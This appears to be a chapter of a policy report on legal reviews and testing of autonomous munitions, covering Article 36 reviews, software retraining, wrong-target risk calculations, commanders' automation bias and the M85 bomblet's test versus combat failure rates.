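When an enemy learns to fool a munition, the army using it will usually try to fix the software. After the fix, the earlier trials apply only to a version the army will no longer launch, so any legal approval that relied on them is also in doubt.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". During the Protocol's negotiation in the 1970s, some states wanted an international body to assess new weapons, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The idea won little support, so each state reviews its own weapons.

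Few states appear to carry out the legal reviews that Article 36 requires. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counts 174 states bound by the article, but only nine had a confirmed review procedure in 2006. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, says fewer than 20 states are known to review weapons and concludes that many parties are probably in breach.

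Among states outside the Protocol, only the United States and Israel are known to review new weapons. The Pentagon has done so since 1974 as a matter of policy. It denies that customary law requires these reviews, according to Michael Meier in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025). The ICRC argues that every state has a duty to conduct them. Buchan thinks the general duty to ensure respect for the law of war requires a review before fielding, but not the earlier and broader reviews that Article 36 requires.

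American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. They then consider restrictions on its use. The ICRC advises reviewers to judge a weapon in its normal or expected use. Test results help show what effects that use would have.

A reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions. For example, if tests show that the searching munition attacks buses half hidden by leaves, a lawyer could approve it for open country but not for orchards. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, want reviewers to restrict autonomous weapons wherever the weapons can't comply with the law predictably and reliably. Buchan suggests limiting some weapons to defence or to stable surroundings, or requiring direct human control throughout.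 If no condition is enough, the state can't use the weapon.

### Targeting rules inside the software

A lawyer who reviews an ordinary bomb asks whether a crew can aim it at a military target. The crew and its commander later decide which target to attack, and they must follow the rules on attacks when they do. In an autonomous munition, software makes part of that decision, so the reviewer must also ask whether it attacks only what the commander may lawfully attack. Goussac and Liivoja note that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack may therefore become relevant to legal reviews, which have traditionally centred on the rules about weapons themselves.

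The lawyer has to rely on testers to answer this question, because a neural network contains no written rule about buses that the lawyer could read. Backstrom and Henderson (2013), in *New capabilities in warfare*, argued that developers therefore need to know the law and lawyers need to know how troops will use the weapon. But the details of a weapon are often so secret that the lawyer, the engineer and the operator aren't all allowed to see them. Laboratory scores alone can also badly mislead a lawyer. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2008 report by Pentagon advisers, which found that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable on real data.

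Private companies own much of the evidence. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and ownership claims can stop it from reaching the state, which remains legally responsible for the review. The reviewers also may not know what to ask for. The UK Ministry of Defence (2016) described a team of qualified lawyers from the navy, army and air force, usually on three-year postings. They know military operations well, but a lawyer with no training in statistics may spend much of the posting learning how to assess test results, including why 300 trials on ten vehicles provide less evidence than 300 trials spread across 300 vehicles.

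Buchan raises the deeper objection that a good test record may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain how a network distinguishes soldiers from civilians. This is too strong as a general claim, because a long record from varied trials is evidence even without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it had worked in many different patients. The objection is much stronger when conditions change. For example, a radar network that has learned to recognise the ground around a vehicle will stop performing well once the vehicle moves.

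Other critics doubt that these reviews justify governments' reliance on them. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the rule, points out that no international body oversees the reviews, no agreed standard governs them and no state has to publish the results. Sanders and Copeland concede that standard methods are lacking and that few states have experience with reviews, but still consider a properly conducted review crucial.

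A legal review can turn a weakness measured in testing into a restriction that commanders have to obey, which a test report can't do. But the critics are right that legal approval doesn't make up for thin evidence. To answer part of that criticism, states could exchange information about their review procedures and define good practice together, as France has proposed. A government could, for instance, say how many independent trials its reviewers expect without revealing how any particular weapon performed.

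### Which changes need new tests

The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive requires engineers to check and test any change made after a weapon's initial operational test, to make sure the change has not degraded "critical safety features". They must use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. The directive doesn't say whether leaving civilian vehicles alone counts as a critical safety feature, though it surely should.

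The tests also have to identify any new *operating state*, which the directive defines as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. In the simplest version, the searching munition's operating states are its modes. A *state transition matrix* shows which states can follow each state. The munition's matrix might look like this:

| From | To transit | To search | To dive | To disarmed |
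|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Dive | No | No | – | Yes |
| Disarmed | No | No | No | – |

Suppose an update adds a waiting mode, in which the munition circles a suspected tank until a second munition confirms it. This new operating state needs its own tests. Testers might check what happens if the confirmation never comes, or if the tank drives into a village while the munition waits.

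Another update might let the munition abandon a dive and resume its search. This would change one "No" in the matrix to "Yes" without adding a mode. The munition could then attempt several attacks in one flight, and it might resume searching from a low height and an odd angle with little time left. Changes to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system, because they can produce sequences of events that no earlier test included. Adding the waiting mode also changes the matrix, so it could lead to both kinds of test. The independent test office, which has lost half its staff, decides how much testing either change needs.

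A substantially different version of a weapon needs a new senior review only if it falls outside the earlier approval, so a broadly worded approval allows more changes without a new review. For example, approval for "armoured vehicles" leaves more room for later changes than approval for "armoured vehicles in open country by day".

This rule covers only changes to the weapon, so a new enemy decoy does not trigger another senior review if the munition stays the same. The armed service that owns the munition must instead monitor whether changes in the munition's surroundings require more testing.

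### A model retrained on new pictures

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them, and the attacker then updates the weapons' software.

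In a hypothetical example of such an update, the searching munition used to find 90 per cent of tanks, but it finds only 30 per cent of those covered in tyres. Engineers add 2,000 pictures of covered tanks to the training data and retrain the network overnight. The new version finds 85 per cent of covered tanks.

The engineers then run a *regression test*, which repeats old tests to check that nothing has become worse. They replay 10,000 recorded encounters with civilian vehicles. The old and new versions would each attack 20 of these vehicles, a wrong-target rate of 0.2 per cent. But only eight vehicles are the same in both cases, so the new version has corrected 12 mistakes and introduced 12 others. If most of the new mistakes involve tractors, the munition has become more dangerous in farmland even though its overall error rate is the same.

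The recordings also contain hardly any civilian vehicles loaded with tyres, because nobody thought tyres mattered when the recordings were made. The network may have learned that a heap of tyres means a tank, and the regression test could not have revealed this. To check, a tester photographs 200 lorries and farm trailers carrying tyres. The old version would have attacked one of them and the new version attacks 18, so the attack rate for such vehicles has risen from 0.5 to 9 per cent.

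Recordings are also limited to what the seeker detected on the old version's flight path. The new version may turn towards a different vehicle and approach it from an angle that no recording contains. Live trials can show this, but the 299 clean encounters needed to support a limit of 1 per cent would take 12 days at 25 encounters a day.

Whether the retrained munition needs anything beyond a regression test depends on whose rules apply.

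| Rule | Does retraining trigger it? |
|---|---|
| US directive: check safety features after any change | Yes |
| US directive: tailored tests of a new operating state | Probably not, since the modes are the same |
| US directive: possible retest of the whole system | Probably not, since the matrix is the same |
| US directive: new senior review | Only if the change is substantial and outside the earlier approval |
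| US Army: new legal review | Only if the intended use or expected effects change substantially |
| Britain: further legal review | Yes, if the munition's capability has changed |
| Article 36, as Buchan reads it | Only if the change is material |

McKee and Colclough want the army to decide when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review, which implies that current policy leaves this unclear. Buchan gives the example of making a drone lighter to save fuel, which needs no review, and of turning software that defends a state's own networks into software that attacks the enemy's, which does. These are easy cases, and retraining falls between them. Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, says that how much a system must change before it counts as new is one of the questions still being debated in the field.

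Several of these rules depend on the weapon's purpose or modes. The retrained munition has the same purpose, intended targets and modes, yet it attacks different vehicles. The wrong-target rate would be a better trigger for a new legal review. The original review could state the highest acceptable rate for each important kind of vehicle and surroundings, and an update would go back to the lawyers if tests could no longer show that the weapon stayed within those limits. The retrained munition would go back because of the trailers, but a harmless update would not be delayed.

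### Updates within days

Twelve days of trials would be quick in peacetime, but in Ukraine they could take up most of the useful life of an update. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, concluded that both sides were developing new drones and defences against them in cycles of two weeks to three months, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine Penetrates The Fog Of War*. If the enemy changes its methods every two weeks, the results of 12 days of trials are out of date two days after the trials end. With a three-month cycle, the results stay current for about 11 weeks.

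Individual repairs can be faster still. Catarina Buchatskiy and Viktoriia Honcharuk, of a defence research institute in Kyiv, describe the process in *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (2026). A platoon commander near Kupyansk whose ground robot fails can send the manufacturer a 15-second video on the messaging app Signal and, if all goes well, receive a software patch or a new part within days. The quickest companies send updates over the air and have engineers who visit the front. Slower ones test on their own ranges, with their own pilots, in conditions different from those at the front. The Cipher Brief cites reports that jam-resistant antennas on Russian drones also receive new software every few months.

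These cases show how fast armies can change software, but not how fast they can find out whether the new version attacks the wrong things. Many of the machines have a human operator, so a bad patch may waste a drone without letting faulty software choose the target. Feedback is also uneven, because soldiers complain quickly when a drone misses a tank, but nobody may report that a munition hit a bus 15 kilometres behind the front, especially if the munition was destroyed in the strike. The label "tested in Ukraine" means little by itself. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk say that it can describe a system that units refined over several rotations at the front, or a drone that somebody flew once in a field near Lviv.

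Frequent updates also create more chances to make a mistake. Suppose one update in ten makes the munition noticeably more dangerous to civilians, and automated tests catch four out of five of these. Each update then has a 2 per cent chance of putting a more dangerous version into service. After 50 updates, or about a year of weekly releases, the chance that at least one such version has reached the troops is 64 per cent.

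There is still good reason to update the software, because munitions that no longer recognise tanks keep searching among civilian vehicles. The difficulty is finding out which updates are dangerous before the enemy makes those updates obsolete.

### Weapons that learn in use

These rules assume that somebody decides to change the software. A weapon that kept learning after launch would change without such a decision, so testers and lawyers would never have a finished version to examine. Lundgren and Wood think armies almost certainly could not test such weapons well enough to field them permissibly. Read literally, the American directive leads to the same result, because a munition that altered its own network in flight would need retesting in flight. But the directive doesn't mention learning in use.

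Fifty munitions that each learned from what they encountered would also soon have 50 different networks, so good behaviour by one would be weak evidence about the others. An enemy could try to feed them misleading examples. Nobody might notice when many small changes had added up to a material change, which is when Buchan would require a new legal review. He rejects continuous review throughout an AI weapon's life, an approach he attributes to Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders and to Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews. His position is reasonable for software that stays fixed between releases, but for a weapon that learns continuously it would work only if somebody measured the changes continuously.

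Designers can get most of the benefit of learning without letting munitions learn in flight. Munitions can record sensor data, and engineers can pool the recordings, retain one network for retraining, test it and install it on every munition, so everyone knows which version is in use. Designers who still want some learning after launch could confine it to tasks such as steadying the munition in wind, and freeze the network that picks targets. A separate verified monitor could still enforce the limits on area and time. Even then, testers would have to check that changes in how the munition flies didn't give the seeker unfamiliar views of vehicles.

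### Faster tests and faster reviews

Nathan Wood and Jesse Hamilton (2026) accept in *Winning by the Rules* that testing a model can take longer than building the next version. They argue that cutting bureaucracy can't remove this problem, because small changes to the training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. They also think that a review that starts only when a weapon is ready comes too late. If it finds a defect, engineers must rework every later version they have already built on the faulty one.

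Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to give advice during development if the company wants it. Such an adviser might have asked about farm trailers full of tyres before anyone retrained the munition's network, and raising such questions early could save a lot of time. But an adviser who works at the company's discretion may see only what the company chooses to show, and may find it awkward to condemn a product after months of helping to build it. Wood and Hamilton don't propose these advisers as a form of oversight, so a separate reviewer would still have to make the final judgment. The advice also wouldn't shorten the 12 days of live trials.

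Military lawyers have mostly proposed moving the review closer to the front. Meier wants lawyers in operational and tactical units to do the reviews, with help from the specialists who now do them in the Pentagon. McKee and Colclough call the army's central office a single point of failure. They suggest, among other changes, that headquarters review the basic system once and that lawyers in each theatre of war review modifications.

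This seems sensible for changes that people can see and understand, such as a different grenade on a drone that soldiers fly by hand. It is much riskier for a retrained network. Buchan warns that commanders and their legal advisers in the field may lack the technical knowledge to review AI, or may be unable to reach anyone who has it. A brigade lawyer who gets a new model and a note that it "finds more tanks" can sign the approval but doesn't have enough information to review the change.

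The delegation would work better if headquarters agreed in advance which changes the theatre could approve and which tests each one had to pass. American regulators already do something similar for medical devices. They can approve a manufacturer's plan for making and testing future software changes, and changes that follow the plan then need no new application. For the munition, such a plan might allow retraining on new pictures of tanks if the updated version passed a fixed regression test, a fresh test on local civilian vehicles and a short series of live trials. Headquarters would still have to approve any new class of target.

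Automated tests make this feasible, but engineers need to keep adding recordings, or they will gradually tune each version to the same pictures. Good records matter too. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a Pentagon instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and important datasets involved. It also requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. The instruction should make it easier to match test results to software versions, but a person who approves a change by reading the code can't tell from it how a retrained network will treat trailers.

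Retesting after software changes doesn't help if the enemy changes while the software stays the same. The 2023 directive relies on monitoring to detect this and sets no expiry date for test results. An expiry date would be a useful backup, because monitoring fails when nobody reports mistakes. But a single date for the whole weapon would make little sense. Tests of the motor may hold for years if the munition is stored properly, while tests against decoys may be worthless within weeks, as Excalibur's test results were against Russian jamming.

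As a rough calculation, if the enemy makes an important change every six weeks on average, at unpredictable times, there is a 28 per cent chance that it has made one within two weeks of the last trial, and a 63 per cent chance within six weeks. To keep that chance below one in four, results against countermeasures would have to expire after 12 days, which is as long as the live trials took.

An army could not repeat the full series that often for every weapon. It could run a smaller check, perhaps 30 encounters with the latest known decoys and local vehicles, and extend the expiry date if nothing had changed. Thirty encounters are too few to show that the wrong-target rate is low, but they would have an 80 per cent chance of exposing a new weakness that made the munition wrongly attack one vehicle in 19. If the check failed or nobody had time for it, the munition could revert to a more restricted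 use, such as attacks in areas that civilians have left. The commander would need to see the software version, approved conditions and expiry date together, because a good test result for last month's version could otherwise be mistaken for a result for the version on the launcher.

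## From test results to the expected effects of one attack

Before commanders use an ordinary bomb, their staff look up its likely effects in tables and software that specialists have built from tests. Commanders rarely read the test reports themselves. Specialists could build similar tables for a searching munition, but they would have to include numbers that existing tables leave out.

### Effectiveness tables and hazard circles

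In the United States, the tables come from a programme that the Pentagon set up in 1968. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report by the Pentagon's independent test office on the programme's work in 2025, describes three kinds of data behind them: how a warhead does damage and how often it works, how easily a target breaks, and how accurate the weapon is. Engineers track the debris that penetrating rounds throw off behind armour, for instance, and fire fragments into bundles of wire to see what cuts them. Software then combines the data to estimate the final aim point, the delivery conditions and the number of weapons needed. For example, if one bomb has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a bunker, two have a 91 per cent chance, provided their results are independent.

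A related method estimates harm to civilians. The version that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) issued starts with two errors. The delivery error is the radius around the aim point within which 90 per cent of weapons land. The location error is the radius around the recorded coordinates within which the target really lies 90 per cent of the time. Analysts combine them as

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²),

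so errors of 6 and 8 metres give a total of 10 metres. They also allow for the reach of the warhead's blast and fragments, and draw a hazard circle around the target. At the first three of five levels of analysis, an unprotected person standing outside the circle should have less than a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds.

If the circle contains no homes, schools or other protected objects, the rating is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, analysts move to a more detailed level, where they may choose a smaller weapon or a fuze that delays the explosion until the warhead is buried. At the fifth level they estimate casualties, partly from tables of population density. If the estimate exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement, the strike goes through a special approval process for sensitive targets.

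The result informs the commander's judgment but does not replace it. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' doctrine centre, describes its method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. The estimates also need to be checked against real strikes. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that a Joint Staff study called for this in 2010 and a follow-up did so again in 2018. DOT&E now describes a multiyear effort to collect strike records to check the effectiveness tools.

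### What the tools assume

In the American method, the analysts who estimate the damage first check whether anyone has positively identified the target. They don't make that identification themselves, and if nobody has made it, they stop. They assume that the weapon and its guidance work as designed, and they leave out civilians whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as people in passing cars.

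These assumptions already matter for ordinary weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets, so the estimate leaves out the most common cause of the harm it is meant to predict. (They issued a newer edition in July 2024, which may differ in detail.)

The omissions are more serious for the searching munition. Its software identifies the target after launch, and it may attack other things by mistake, including passing cars. Analysts also have no aim point around which to draw a circle. They could draw one around a typical tank, but the circle would be small because the warhead is small, and the rating might well be low. That rating would not account for the munition hitting a bus by mistake, which would put everyone on board inside the circle.

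One part of the method still applies. For moving targets, analysts may draw the circles around civilian buildings instead and treat a strike outside every circle as low risk. Suppose the munition's hazard radius is 50 metres and its ten-square-kilometre search area contains 200 scattered houses. The circles cover at most 16 per cent of the area, and engineers could program the munition not to strike inside them. This would protect people at home from an attack on a tank nearby but do very little for people in vehicles.

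### The chance of a wrong strike

To estimate the risk to those vehicles, the commander needs two more numbers: the wrong-target rate under today's conditions, p, and the number of civilian vehicles the munition will meet before it finds a tank, m. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it strikes a civilian vehicle first is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If a munition meets 40 civilian vehicles before a tank, the chance that it wrongly strikes one of them is 33 per cent if p, the chance of error for each vehicle, is 1 per cent, and 4 per cent if p is 0.1 per cent. If the commander launches ten such munitions under the same conditions, the expected number of wrong strikes is 3.3 or 0.4 respectively.

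The 1 per cent figure is the highest rate consistent with 300 clean trials at 95 per cent confidence, not an estimate of the munition's actual rate. The commander therefore can't rule out a 33 per cent chance of a wrong strike, but has no particular reason to think the chance is that high. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion gives a chance of about 12 per cent, or an expected 1.2 wrong strikes from ten munitions.

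Which of these figures is right matters mainly when it would change the commander's decision. If the attack would be acceptable even at 33 per cent, perhaps because the vehicles are abandoned, the commander can go ahead without knowing the true rate. If it would be unacceptable even at 4 per cent, better software tests are unlikely to change that. The decision is hard when the attack would be acceptable at 4 per cent but not at 33, because it then depends on evidence that the 300 trials don't provide.

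The calculation also assumes that the 40 risks are independent. Adding them up gives an upper limit of 40 per cent whether or not they are, so for one munition the assumption makes little difference to the worst case. It matters more with ten munitions, because they share the same software faults. A commander who can observe the first strike therefore has a good reason to launch one munition and wait before launching the rest.

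The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble today's attack. If the attack is at dusk and only 30 trials took place at dusk, the upper limit on the error rate is 9.5 per cent, and the commander can't rule out a 98 per cent chance of a wrong strike among 40 vehicles.

### How many vehicles, and who is in them

The number of civilian vehicles the munition encounters before its first tank depends partly on how many tanks the enemy has in the area. Suppose the munition encounters vehicles in random order, never encounters the same one twice and recognises every tank. With 40 civilian vehicles and T tanks in the area, it encounters an average of 40/(T + 1) civilian vehicles before the first tank.

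| Tanks in the area | Civilian vehicles met first, on average | Chance of a wrong strike if p is 1% | If p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 33% | 3.9% |
| One | 20 | 18% | 2.0% |
| Three | 10 | 9% | 1.0% |
| Ten | 4 | 4% | 0.4% |

The munition is most dangerous to civilians when the tanks have already left, so old intelligence about the enemy can raise the risk as much as worse software would. Tanks that the munition fails to recognise also raise the risk.

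The count of civilian vehicles can also be wrong. If a drone's camera finds only four in five, a count of 40 means about 50 are there. The American method normally accepts pictures up to 90 days old, which may be good enough for houses but is useless for counting cars.

The commander also has to estimate how many people wrong strikes would harm. Suppose 38 of the vehicles are cars with two people in each, and two are buses carrying 30 each. If the munition attacks 1 per cent of vehicles whatever their type, the expected number of people in a wrongly struck vehicle is 1.1 per munition. If it instead attacks one in five buses and no cars, the average rate for the 40 vehicles is still 1 per cent, but the expected number of people is about 11. The commander could miss this difference with a single wrong-target rate, and so needs separate rates at least for the vehicles that carry the most people.

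### Limits on use in place of more testing

A commander can reduce the risk by reducing the number of civilians the munition can encounter, even without learning anything new about the software. Suppose the district has four civilian vehicles per square kilometre when the search starts, and another six per square kilometre arrive every hour. The table shows the worst case, in which the munition finds no tank and encounters every civilian vehicle.

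| Search | Civilian vehicles met | Chance of a wrong strike if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km² for an hour | 100 | 63% |
| 10 km² for ten minutes | 50 | 39% |
| 2 km² for ten minutes | 10 | 10% |

The smaller, shorter search cuts the risk from 63 to 10 per cent. To support the same figure for the full search, testers would have to show a wrong-target rate of about 0.1 per cent, which takes nearly 3,000 error-free trials instead of 300.

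These limits make the weapon less useful militarily, because a munition that searches two square kilometres for ten minutes helps only if somebody already knows roughly where the tanks are. The commander needs less evidence about the software but better and more recent information about the enemy. The verified monitor also has to enforce these limits in flight.

Restricting the type of target lowers the rate at which a weapon attacks the wrong targets. The ICRC compares a weapon that responds to the sound, shape and course of an enemy submarine with one designed to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is less likely to trigger the anti-submarine weapon, but fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind of truck as the soldiers, and trials cannot show who will be driving.

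The setting can make an even larger difference. If a weapon searches a stretch of open sea for a warship and three merchant ships are present, a wrong-target rate of 1 per cent gives at most a 3 per cent chance of hitting one of them. In a town with 2,000 civilian vehicles, a munition that encountered all of them would almost certainly attack at least one at that rate. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 86 per cent. To support a 3 per cent chance in the town, testers would need about 200,000 trials without a wrong-target error.

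Counts also stay valid for longer at sea. A merchant ship travelling at 15 knots takes about an hour to cross a box 30 kilometres wide, while a car at 60 kilometres an hour crosses a three-kilometre search area in three minutes. A patrol aircraft can therefore give a naval commander a count that is still roughly right when the weapon arrives. This advantage disappears in a crowded strait. A single mistake at sea can also sink a ship with all its crew.

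The ICRC has called for limiting autonomous weapons to areas where no civilians are present. This would make m zero, so the wrong-target rate wouldn't matter. The commander must then be sure that no civilians are in the area. That may be realistic for a fenced minefield or a patch of ocean, but it is much harder for farmland behind a moving front, where people come back to feed their animals.

### What the commander has to be told

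In the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, starts with a commander who already has the weapon and is about to begin an operation. By then the commander can't change the weapon's reliability, testing or legal review. Kwik therefore says the state has to provide training, accuracy figures and a clear statement of where the weapon works, and the commander has to apply them to the attack.

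Kwik calls that statement the "intended operational environment". His example is daytime use against regular forces in low- to medium-density towns and suburbs, without extreme weather. Programmers, reviewers and commanders would all use the same statement, so a commander who stayed within it could rely on the reviewers' legal assessment. A commander planning the next attack has no time to study half a dozen accuracy measures, so Kwik also provides flowcharts, in which some paths end in "reject use".

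This idea is practical enough for a commander to apply under pressure, but Kwik goes too far in saying that it offers commanders guarantees. A suburb has far more traffic when school lets out than an hour earlier, and an enemy can bring new decoys into an environment that otherwise fits the description. The statement shows where the testers' evidence applies, but the commander still needs to know how strong that evidence is.

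For the searching munition, a useful statement might fit on a card:

- tested in open farmland, mostly by day, without jamming;
- attacked none of 300 civilian vehicles, but could still attack up to one in 100;
- only 30 trials at dusk, and none with harvesters;
- if each munition meets 40 civilian vehicles, up to one munition in three could hit one.

The last line matters most because commanders decide on launches, not individual encounters. "At least 99 per cent of civilian vehicles left alone" and "up to one launch in three hits a civilian vehicle" can describe the same munition on the same day, but many people would approve a launch if given the first description and refuse it if given the second.

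In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues that designers must make it possible for commanders to understand an autonomous weapon's capabilities and limitations and pass this knowledge on to their forces. Commanders must also be able to limit at least when and where the weapon operates, and to investigate when it does something unexpected. Miller adds that commanders can't rely on an assurance from their superiors if they should have known it was unreliable.

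Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a 2023 political declaration on military AI that calls for commanders to use "appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as making conscious decisions informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target and the surroundings. The declaration also urges states to train people well enough to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

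A short course could teach staff officers to work out the chance of a wrong strike, since the arithmetic is no harder than that used to estimate collateral damage. American analysts qualify to make collateral damage estimates after five days, or about 40 hours of work, according to a course outline from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). Recognising when an attack falls outside the tested conditions would take more practice.

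### Relying too much on the machine

A clear warning helps only if people act on it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with 135 people in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

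The participants' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time. They changed their answer only about 1 per cent of the time when the robot agreed, but 58 per cent of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy then fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance. The robot had given the usual warnings that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but these did not prevent the problem.

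The task was an artificial memory test, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to model how armed forces identify targets. Participants never found out whether they had been right, but that is fairly realistic, since strikes on the wrong target far behind the front may go unreported.

*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a simpler experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants tried to pick out a terrorist from several people. When they heard that an AI had identified a particular person, 35 per cent chose that person, but nobody did without the AI's answer. Some said they did so because artificial intelligence doesn't make mistakes.

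Soldiers may do better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The public sample came from an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which used aircraft as the targets and varied whether the advice was right and how much testing and training the adviser supposedly had.

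The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their training may be the reason, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes. The cadets were not under fire, and they had not spent a month watching the same software make no mistakes.

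That last difference could matter a great deal. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when its accuracy was consistently high than when it varied.

In all these experiments, people received advice about one target at a time, so the results apply most directly to operators who approve or supervise individual strikes. The commander of the searching munition may be tempted instead to assume that because the weapon passed testing, this attack will be safe. The experiments give some reason to expect that mistake, but they don't measure it.

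Software may also supply m, the number of civilian vehicles. Kahn and colleagues describe the US military's Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to help identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. If a system like this also counts the civilian vehicles, the commander depends on one program for m and another for p, and has only minutes to question either.

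### Commanders and the insides of their weapons

Commanders have never needed to understand how their weapons work inside. Few pilots, for example, could draw the circuits of a guided bomb. Kwik notes that people likewise drive to work without knowing how the engine runs. It can therefore seem unfair to expect commanders to understand a weapon's inner workings just because it contains a neural network.

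This is a good objection to any demand that commanders understand the network's calculations. But Kwik also explains why the comparison does not hold. An experienced commander can judge without special training when a rocket launcher would endanger civilians, but experience would not reveal that a reflection from a stained-glass window can make an otherwise reliable autonomous weapon fail.

Range tables work for artillery because testers know which conditions matter, such as wind, temperature and the angle of the barrel. Small changes in these conditions usually move the shell by small amounts, so a gunner can safely estimate a result between two lines of the table. A neural network may ignore a bus in every test but attack it when someone ties a mattress to the roof. A table of its test results leaves out conditions that change its behavior, and neither the commander nor the testers can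 tell which ones are missing.

A commander can ask a soldier what he or she would do about a bus with a strange load, and the soldier can hesitate on seeing one, even though nobody fully understands soldiers' brains either. The munition will pause only if engineers have built in a check that detects that the load is strange.

The objection therefore works well for weapons such as the Harpy, for which engineers can list the triggers. For a munition with a neural seeker, the commander needs either a much larger and more varied test record or an area where an unforeseen mistake could harm very few civilians.

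## What tests predicted and what happened in use

A commander who relies on test results needs to know how well such results predicted performance in earlier wars. Few weapons allow a fair comparison, which requires both published test results and a careful count of what happened in combat.

One of the best-documented comparisons between testing and use involves the M85, an Israeli bomblet. It has no sensors and explodes wherever it lands, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and its failures are duds rather than attacks on the wrong target. But people counted its duds both on a test range and on a battlefield, so the M85 shows how much test conditions can matter.

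### The M85 in Norway and Lebanon

An artillery shell carries 49 M85s and releases them above the target. Each should explode when it lands, and a backup mechanism should destroy it if it doesn't.

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reports that British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74 per cent of their M85 bomblets would fail. That April, a minister told Parliament that the "proven maximum" failure rate for the army's 155 mm bomblet shell was 2 per cent (Hansard, 2003). British gunners fired 102,802 of the bomblets, so a rate of 0.74 per cent would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked in the area remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4,000 to 8,000 in all. Nobody kept systematic records, so his estimate rests mostly on memory.

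In 2006 Norway tested its own stock of cluster shells by firing 192 of them at a flat field of sand and gravel, where sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion. Of the 9,408 bomblets in the shells, 104 failed. Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon the same year. King and colleagues later had clearance teams search several sites there, count the duds and work out from the debris how many shells had opened over each site. Three sites provided enough evidence to calculate a failure rate.

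| Source of the figure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| British commanders' assumption, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Test of British stock in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Test of Norwegian stock, 2006, smaller propellant charge | 0.92% |
| Test of Norwegian stock, 2006, larger propellant charge | 1.47% |
| Three sites in Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

The researchers knew of the Lebanese sites because someone had reported unexploded bomblets there, so the sample omits any shells that left none. This bias is probably too small to explain the gap. If each bomblet had a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, 39 per cent of shells would leave at least one dud. Counting only those shells would raise the apparent failure rate to about 2.6 per cent, still well below 10 per cent. The bias would be larger if a few bad shells produced most of the duds, but the similar rates at the three sites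 give little sign of that. The researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly. Including them would have raised the failure rate.

Several differences between the range and the battlefield probably contributed. The Israeli bomblets were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones. Some Israeli guns can use a larger propellant charge than the Norwegian guns could, which spins the shell faster and puts more stress on the bomblets. Many bomblets also got caught in olive trees. But the tests used Norwegian and British stock, not Israeli, so nobody can tell how much of the gap in results came from the guns, the ground or the bomblets.

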